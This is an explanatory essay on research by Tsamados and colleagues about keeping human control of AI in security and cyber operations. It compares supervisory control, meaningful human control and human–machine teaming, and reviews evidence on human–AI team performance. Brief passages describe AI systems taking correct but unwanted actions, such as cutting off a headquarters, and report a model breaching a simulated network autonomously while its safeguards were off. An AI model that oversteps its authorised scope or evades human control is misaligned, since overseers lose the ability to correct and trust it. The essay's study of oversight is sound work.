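Ten of the 13 recommendations are for policymakers. Several would help people use AI against climate change by setting up an observatory to record what works, improving shared climate data and reserving money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Another is for ethical audits of systems that use personal data or try to change behaviour, with a right for those affected to contest the design. The rest of the ten would address AI's own footprint through cleaner data centres for researchers, common standards for reporting emissions, and public funding that depends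 on applicants reporting their energy use. The last three recommendations are that journals, conferences and software libraries publish energy figures and reward efficiency as well as accuracy.

Most of these measures are sensible, and with a reporting rule the authors would not have had to guess about GPT-3. Their weakness is that conditions on European research grants affect universities but not OpenAI or Google, which were training the largest models with their own money, mostly outside Europe. Carbon labels could affect such companies if the EU required them for products sold there, an option the authors mention only briefly.

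The EU has since moved partly in that direction. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires most developers who offer general-purpose models in Europe to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must show this to regulators on request but need not publish it, so an outside researcher repeating the GPT-3 calculation for a newer model might still have to guess.

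## AI in national security and the case for human–machine teaming

Tsamados's doctorate is about security, which the climate papers don't cover. In September 2022 the Alan Turing Institute published a report on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, which Tsamados wrote with Taddeo (the lead author), Marta Ziosi, Luca Gilli and Shalini Kurapati. The five researchers address what they call the predictability problem. They define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?"

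Predictability in this sense is different from accuracy. A system that defends a military network might keep intruders out by disconnecting a headquarters. It would have achieved its goal, and an engineer might later trace every step that led there, but nobody would have expected the disconnection. The authors count such correct but unwanted results as part of the problem, along with ordinary errors. They don't think testing can remove the problem, because no developer can account for every source of error, and even a system without faults may do something unforeseen once it is in use.

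After reviewing British, European and American policy, the authors make eight recommendations. Their main advice is to govern teams of people and machines instead of AI systems alone, with common standards for putting a team together, certificates for how predictable its AI is, and audits of the whole team. They also suggest adapting the industrial safety principle of keeping risk as low as reasonably practical. The more serious the decisions a system supports, the less risk is acceptable and the greater the duty of care on the people who design, develop and use it.

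The safety principle works best when engineers can estimate a risk, as they can for a boiler with a known failure rate. An organisation with an unpredictable system would have to estimate the risk of behaviour it has not foreseen. Taddeo and colleagues accept that the principle would not be enough without further policy, guidance and training.

### The doctoral question

Tsamados's thesis examines how people can keep control of AI in computer network operations. It tests existing frameworks for human control in this setting, which Grand Union DTP describes as high-stakes and little-studied, and proposes an approach based on human–machine teaming, in which people and AI systems work as partners and divide tasks as circumstances change. The question has become more pressing since Tsamados began the thesis. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), an American research agenda,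 describes AI agents that already plan and carry out complex tasks in defence and attack.

Tsamados and colleagues made the case for teaming in *Human control of AI systems*, published in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2024. They focus on control during use, rather than decisions made before deployment or reviews afterwards. They define this control as the decisions and actions by which human operators ensure that AI systems are effective, which includes being safe, ethical and legal as well as good at the task.

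The paper's examples come mostly from air defence and aviation, not computer networks. The paper focuses on defence and security because researchers have studied human control there for decades and because failures can be so harmful. It suggests that a method acceptable in such a dangerous field may also be acceptable in healthcare or transport. This is uncertain, because missile crews have drills and a chain of command that hospital wards and car drivers lack.

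### Supervisory control

The usual approach is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system and oversees its work. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into planning a task, programming the computer to do it, monitoring the result, intervening when necessary and learning from experience. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank also set out ten levels of automation, which people still use to describe how much a machine does on its own.

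| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job after the human has done everything else |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options |
| 3 | Also suggests an option, which the human need not follow |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the human may or may not take |
| 5 | Selects an action and takes it if the human approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it |
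| 7 | Does the whole job and tells the human what it did |
| 8 | Does the whole job and tells the human only if asked |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides what to tell the human |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job and, if it does, whether to tell the human |

From level 7 upwards, the human learns about an action too late to prevent it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), which discusses the 2024 paper, draws on a distinction between control, which requires the ability to act directly on a system as well as observe it, and oversight, which can consist of observation alone. At the upper levels, a person may have oversight of an individual action but has no control over it.

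Sheridan later said the scale was only a rough way of thinking about machines and people. The scale also gives no guidance on choosing a level or changing it during an operation. Tsamados and colleagues raise four wider objections to supervisory control. The most serious is that supervisors lose situational awareness, their understanding of what is happening in the system and around it.

Their military example is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system with a history of firing on friendly forces and detecting targets that did not exist. The US Army found that training standards were missing, procedures for autonomous operation were unclear, and operators commonly lost track of what was in the air. The authors also cite Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. When the automation failed, the pilots could not work out what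 was wrong or recover the aircraft.

This failure tends to reinforce itself. Operators with little to do lose their skills, miss warning signs and grow complacent, which makes them slower in the next emergency. Their employer may then decide that people are the weak point and buy more automation.

Supervisory control also relies on a fixed division of tasks, which may stop making sense when conditions change. One proposed remedy is to list the conditions in which a system may operate and call in a human when they are not met, but nobody can list every condition in a complicated environment. A long run of good results also encourages automation bias, in which supervisors trust the system too much. Supervisors also tend to concentrate on whether the machine works and neglect whether its actions are legal and morally acceptable. The two concerns can conflict, since investigating a possible legal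 problem may mean switching off a system that is working perfectly.

### Meaningful human control

Scholars and diplomats developed the idea of meaningful human control largely to bring law and morality back into the debate over autonomous weapons. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* (2022) describes the aim as closing "responsibility gaps", cases in which nobody can properly attribute responsibility for a system's actions to a person or group. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to negotiate a binding agreement that would keep human control over the use of force.

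Tsamados and colleagues object that meaningful human control still lacks a shared definition and practical instructions. Discussions usually distinguish weapons that fire only on a human command, weapons that a human can override, and weapons that need no human at all. These categories don't specify how much training the human needs, how well the human must understand the weapon, or how reliable the weapon must be. Someone with two seconds to veto a strike and no idea why the system chose the target would still count as able to override it. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025) also finds that it is still unclear how to put the concept into practice.

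### Why foundation models are harder to supervise

The authors see five further difficulties when the system uses a foundation model, beginning with speed and scale. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (2026) describes security centres that already receive more alerts than they can handle and have too few skilled analysts.

One person may be unable to check every decision a fast AI system makes. Suppose, for illustration, that a system handles 600 alerts an hour and a person needs a minute to check each decision. One supervisor working without breaks can check 60 an hour, or a tenth. If six of the 600 decisions are wrong and the supervisor picks which to check at random, there is a 53% chance of missing all six. Checking everything would take ten supervisors, which removes much of the reason for automating the work.

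One remedy, referring only doubtful cases to an operator, requires the system to identify those cases, and the authors say foundation models are poor at recognising what they cannot do. The models are also non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs, so an operator has no firm idea of normal behaviour to help them spot something odd.

Designing a screen for the operator is also difficult, because the operator will miss a problem if the screen shows too little information or too much. Finally, people who feel they have little influence over an outcome monitor it less carefully and feel less responsible for it, which undermines supervision even when the supervisor has enough time.

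### From supervisor to teammate

Tsamados and colleagues call supervision a form of "negative control" because the person intervenes only to correct something that has gone wrong. People already do more than this with chatbots. They write a prompt, check the answer and try again, so what the system can do depends partly on their skill. Such a system is both more automated than older software and more dependent on people, so it cannot be placed on a scale running from human work to computer work. Tsamados and colleagues want "positive control", in which people contribute to the system's behaviour throughout.

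Human–machine teaming is their way to get it. They use the term strictly, for arrangements in which roles change as the work does and the machine has some autonomy of its own. Adapting work on cooperative AI by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, they give four requirements, which the security centre above can illustrate:

- Shared representations: the analyst and the AI system have compatible pictures of the task, their roles and each other's limits. Both treat an alert from a power station as more urgent than one from an office printer.
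- Communication: each can report a change in its condition or confidence. The system reports that it is seeing an unfamiliar kind of traffic, and the analyst reports being overloaded.
- Commitment: each can lock in a course of action so that the other can rely on it. If the system has undertaken to leave the power station's network alone for an hour, any change it makes there is a sign of a fault or an attack.
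- Conventions: repeated work together produces habits and rules, such as always asking the analyst before disconnecting a hospital.

This is a good description of what a well-run centre would want, but it requires a lot from models that the authors have just called unpredictable. A system that cannot recognise its limits cannot report them to a teammate any better than to a supervisor, and a commitment is of little use if the system may not keep it. The authors regard shared representations as probably the hardest requirement for foundation models, because people cannot readily interpret the models' inner workings.

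Human–machine teaming could help the analyst spend limited time on the right alerts, but conversation with the system also takes time, and positive control needs more human involvement than negative control.

Tsamados and his co-authors acknowledge that they have little evidence for human–machine teaming. They cite a review by Thomas O'Neill and colleagues of 76 experiments on human–machine teams, most of them in laboratories. Typical tasks were search-and-rescue games and a drone simulator in which a pilot, a navigator and a photographer worked together, usually for a short time. Researchers can learn from such studies whether a team finds more victims in a game, but little about the habits a team might build up over a year. They also lack clear measures of whether a team behaves legally and ethically, although teaming is supposed to improve on supervision in this respect. Teaming research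 has mostly focused on performance, with human control a side issue.

### Do human–AI teams perform better?

The largest body of evidence on performance seems discouraging at first. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, human or AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

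The results depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, the combination produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the computer.

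This is stronger evidence against giving a person the final decision than against teaming. In over 95% of the systems, the AI offered advice and a human made the final decision, which is close to levels 3 and 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but too uncertain to rule out chance. Even these were not teams in the sense Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo intend, because the division of work was fixed.

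Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 results that allowed a comparison with AI alone, they did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Combinations that divided the labour did better, which is encouraging for teaming, but the researchers warn that this is a correlation. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each automated stage.

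Some human–AI combinations do better than the average. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which people, a language model, or both decided how much stock to order, always with the help of an ordinary planning algorithm. People advised by the language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the other two groups. They made the final decisions, so giving humans the final say does not always lower performance. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a similar benefit in more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups did best because people and AI make different mistakes. But this gain came from pooling answers, which does not require anyone to share a plan or develop conventions.

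The conventions requirement has hardly been tested fairly. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the experiments behind the 2024 analysis gave people little chance to learn how to work with the AI.

Tsamados and his co-authors also have a reply that does not depend on teams being more accurate. In the fake-review task, the AI alone was four percentage points more accurate than the human–AI combination. An organisation might reasonably accept lower accuracy if a person's involvement made decisions more lawful or easier to challenge, but it would need to measure those gains to justify the choice. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with different designs for teams that decide which patients to treat in a pandemic. Experiments of this kind are more useful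 to the case made in *Human control of AI systems* than another comparison of accuracy.

### Who answers for the team

Calling an AI system a teammate could make it easier to avoid blame. Human teammates share responsibility, so a commander might say the team decided to fire, even though one member was software that nobody can punish or compensate. This would fit the 2021 review's description of agency laundering.

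Tsamados and colleagues could reply that they have ruled this out, since they state that decisions with legal and social consequences need a morally accountable party and that the system cannot be that party. On this reading, teaming describes how the work gets done, while law and command determine who is accountable for it. They could add that positive control should make people feel more responsible, because they take part in the work instead of watching it. This is plausible but would need testing with real teams.

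The reply is incomplete, because the authors also say that operators who lose authority over a system should bear less responsibility for it. This is fair to the operators, but someone else must then bear more, and the paper does not settle who. The predictability report offers a better starting point by placing a duty of care on designers and developers as well as users. An organisation could apply this by naming, before deployment, the person responsible for each kind of decision it lets the system make.

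### What has changed since 2024

The authors submitted the paper in July 2023 and the journal accepted it in April 2024, and two of its remarks on the technology now look dated. One is that foundation models lack the ability to reason and plan. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, emerged in late 2024. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since then, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In December 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). However, the model's cyber safeguards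 were switched off, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave it a head start.

The other remark is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The authors called this slow, costly and unproven at scale, since it relied on outsourced workers reading ever more text. Developers now intervene at more points. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes alignment work that runs from choosing the model's first training data to grading its behaviour in reinforcement learning. The company also reports that the model stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor did. If this holds up in use, it would make commitments between people and AI more realistic.

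Better reasoning strengthens the case for teaming because a model that can plan can also explain its plan to a human teammate, but it also weakens the case by increasing the number of decision tasks on which AI is stronger than people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes from the experimental evidence that adding a person to tasks where AI is already stronger has repeatedly made results worse unless the collaboration was carefully designed. As models improve, the human teammate's contribution has to come increasingly from judgement about law, politics and acceptable risk.

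Tsamados and colleagues concede that supervision could return as the main approach if developers moved to more predictable kinds of AI, such as systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. In weapons, supervision may never need to be replaced. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy in February 2026, calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons systems. Its objection about unreliable reasoning has lost some force since then, but its objection about non-determinism still applies. Tsamados and colleagues also accept in the 2024 paper that some tasks tolerate so little risk that AI would not be worth using even under human control. An armed force that took this view would keep foundation models out of its missiles and continue to supervise simpler machines, using operators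 better trained than the Patriot crews were.
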